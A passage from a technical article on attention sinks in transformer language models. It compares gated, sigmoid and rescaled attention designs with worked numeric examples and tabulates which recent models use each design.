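| Same values for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row has as many parameters as the best one and sits in the same place, but it can at most halve a head's output. With this gate, the first token kept nearly all its attention weight. Sinks shrank only when the gate could reduce a head's output to nearly zero, which is good evidence that many of them had served to keep that output small.

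The other weak gates fit this account. A gate with the same values for all heads can't close one head and leave the rest open. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, so it can't hide that token's content from one attending token and pass it to another. By Qiu and colleagues' own figures, the first token's share of attention fell by more than a third with these two gates, although they write that the gates don't reduce it.

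A common shortcut for finding sinks is to look for extremely large numbers in the residual stream, but the same experiments show that this method can miss sinks. Gating the value vectors reduced the largest of these numbers, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention weight. The large numbers do seem to cause sinks in Llama 3 8B, where the sinks disappeared when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the numbers from forming by removing the output of the first layer's MLP at BOS.

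Gating may not always have this effect. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the drop, but their models had only about one million parameters, so the result is poor evidence about large models. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating removed sinks with short value vectors but increased the number of sinks with longer ones.

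### Reading the gate together with the weight

In a gated model, the score rows (4, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, −5, −5, −5) still both give the first token a weight of 0.948. The gate doesn't indicate which row has the better match, because the model computes it from the attending token's own vector and not from the scores. The gate does show how much of its result the head passes on. If each head has one gate value, a reader can multiply it by the attention weight. A weight of 0.95 with a gate of 0.02 becomes 0.019, and a weight of 0.30 with a gate of 0.90 becomes 0.27. If the value vectors have the same length after projection, the token with the smaller weight adds about 14 times as much.

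With one gate value per coordinate, a single product isn't enough. The token's term is

aᵢⱼ (gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) W_O

and the gate must come before the projection. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the gate is (0.01, 0.9). Before the gate, their terms have norms of 2.7 and 0.1. After it, the norms are 0.027 and 0.09, so the token with a tenth of the weight now adds more than three times as much as the other. The average gate value, 0.455, gives no hint of this reversal.

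Gating may also make the first check less reliable, because a resting head may no longer show a dark column under one token. When the gate is nearly closed, the attention weights hardly affect the output, and training hardly corrects them, because the gradient for each score is multiplied by the gate. A large weight could then fall on a name or a verb as easily as on BOS, which would look like retrieval even though the head adds almost nothing to the output. Qiu and colleagues didn't test for this, but a reader can rule it out by checking the gate's value.

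### Weights with no fixed sum

Sigmoid attention, which Gu and colleagues used to train models without sinks, computes each weight as σ(sᵢⱼ). The first token gets 0.982 in the first example row and 0.269 in the second, so the rows differ here too. But each token with a score of 0 gets 0.5, so the three other tokens in the first row have a total weight of 1.5, more than the first token. Under the softmax, they shared only 0.052.

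A sigmoid weight is therefore not a share of a fixed total. A weight of 0.95 is close to the maximum, but a hundred other tokens in the row may also have a weight of 0.95. Adding tokens to the text doesn't change the existing weights. The head's output is no longer an average of the value vectors, so its length can exceed that of any of them.

Other designs can set a weight to exactly zero, as Ran-Milo's ReLU attention does. *Softpick* (2025) replaces the softmax with a rectified version and reports no attention sinks in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues also tested models that kept the softmax but changed the scale of its normalization, and sinks tended to appear in fewer heads when the scale was smaller.

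Bae and colleagues rescale the softmax weights instead. In their design, the weight becomes

αᵢ aᵢⱼ + (ᾱ − αᵢ) / N

where aᵢⱼ is the plain softmax weight, αᵢ is a number computed from the attending token, ᾱ is a running average of such numbers from training, and N is the number of keys. Suppose ᾱ is 0.5 and the softmax gives the first of four tokens 0.948. If αᵢ is 0.1, that token's weight becomes 0.195 and the others get 0.102 each. If αᵢ is 0.9, the first token gets 0.753 and the others get −0.084 each, so their value vectors are subtracted.

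Both of these rows add up to 0.5. By the formula, any row that covers all N tokens adds up to ᾱ, whatever αᵢ is. In such a row, αᵢ mostly sets the balance between weights that follow the softmax and weights that are spread evenly, so the row sum doesn't show whether the head found a match. Bae and colleagues nevertheless describe the row sum as adapting to each token and report that it varies widely. Rows early in a text, which cover fewer than N tokens, would account for some of that variation.

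### Value vectors still matter

The designs treat the two example rows as follows, with a sink score of 0:

| Design | First token, (4, 0, 0, 0) | First token, (−1, −5, −5, −5) | Row sums | What a token adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.948 | 0.948 | 1 and 1 | aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O |
| Learned sink score | 0.932 | 0.265 | 0.983 and 0.280 | aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O |
| Gate | 0.948 | 0.948 | 1 and 1 | aᵢⱼ (gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) W_O |
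| Sigmoid | 0.982 | 0.269 | 2.48 and 0.29 | aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O |

The value vector appears in every row of the table's last column, so in all of these designs a large weight on a token with a short value vector still adds little to the output. Letting a head attend to nothing makes its weights more informative about whether a token matches the query, but they still don't show how much a matching token contributes.

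*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* measures a head's importance without using value vectors. In gated models, importance is the average gate value. In other models, it is one minus the attention weight on the sink, which is the first token in a plain softmax model and the sink score b in a model that has one. By this measure, a few heads account for most of the total importance in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. But a head that attends to ordinary tokens with short value vectors would also count as important, even though its output is small.

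For plain softmax models, the measure also assumes that the first token adds nothing. In the paper, setting that token's value vector to zero reduced performance only slightly, which supports the assumption. The shortening test by Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggests that it is only approximately true. In models with a learned sink score b, the assumption is exactly true for b, because b has no value vector, but not for any first-token sink that remains.

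### Which models use which design

The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes a learned sink score for each head. The classifications of the other models in the table come from the sources already discussed.

| Model | How a head can write nothing without a sink token | Source |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Learned sink score | OpenAI |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Learned sink score | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
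| DeepSeek-V4 | Learned sink score | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | Gate | *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* |
| Kimi K3 | Gate, in 24 of 93 layers | Rizwan and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3 | No built-in way | Lai and colleagues |
| Llama 3, Qwen3 | No built-in way | *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* |

The entries for Qwen and Kimi K3 are second-hand, so anyone working with these models should confirm them in the released code.

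gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash combine layers that attend to the whole text with sliding-window layers. The window in gpt-oss covers 128 tokens, so most tokens in a long text can't attend to the first token in those layers. A sink score is available at every position, which may be why it greatly improved the sliding-window models in the MiMo-V2-Flash report. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a newer model with the same mix of layers. Its overview of the architecture doesn't mention a sink score and refers to another report for the details.

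In some of these models, a column of the attention map no longer represents a single token that the head compared with all the others. DeepSeek-V4 attends to compressed entries as well as to a window of recent tokens, so a large weight may not belong to any single token. It also uses the same vector as key and value. A no-op sink usually combines a high-scoring key with a short value vector, which is harder to produce when the two are the same vector, so the sink score may be especially useful there.

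MiniMax-M3 applies the plain softmax to part of the text. For each token, a small extra network selects blocks of earlier tokens, and the heads attend only to those. In the 109-billion-parameter version that Lai and colleagues tested, the network selected 16 blocks of 128 tokens. A token outside those blocks has a weight of zero because the network didn't select its block, not because the head compared the token and found no match. The network learned to select the first block without being forced to, and all the heads shown in two sample layers gave the first token a substantial weight. A dark first column in this model's attention map is therefore as ambiguous as in other models that use the plain softmax.

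Many layers in recent models have no softmax weights. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of linear attention besides its 24 gated layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three such linear layers for every layer of full attention. These linear layers store the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the memory. Older content fades over time. Attention maps cover only about a quarter of the layers in these two models, and a token can influence a later one through the other layers without receiving any weight on a map.

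Outsiders can't check which design closed models use, because their developers publish neither the weights nor a full description of the attention layers. The gpt-oss model card describes only OpenAI's open models. Without the weights, outsiders also can't produce an attention map for a closed model.
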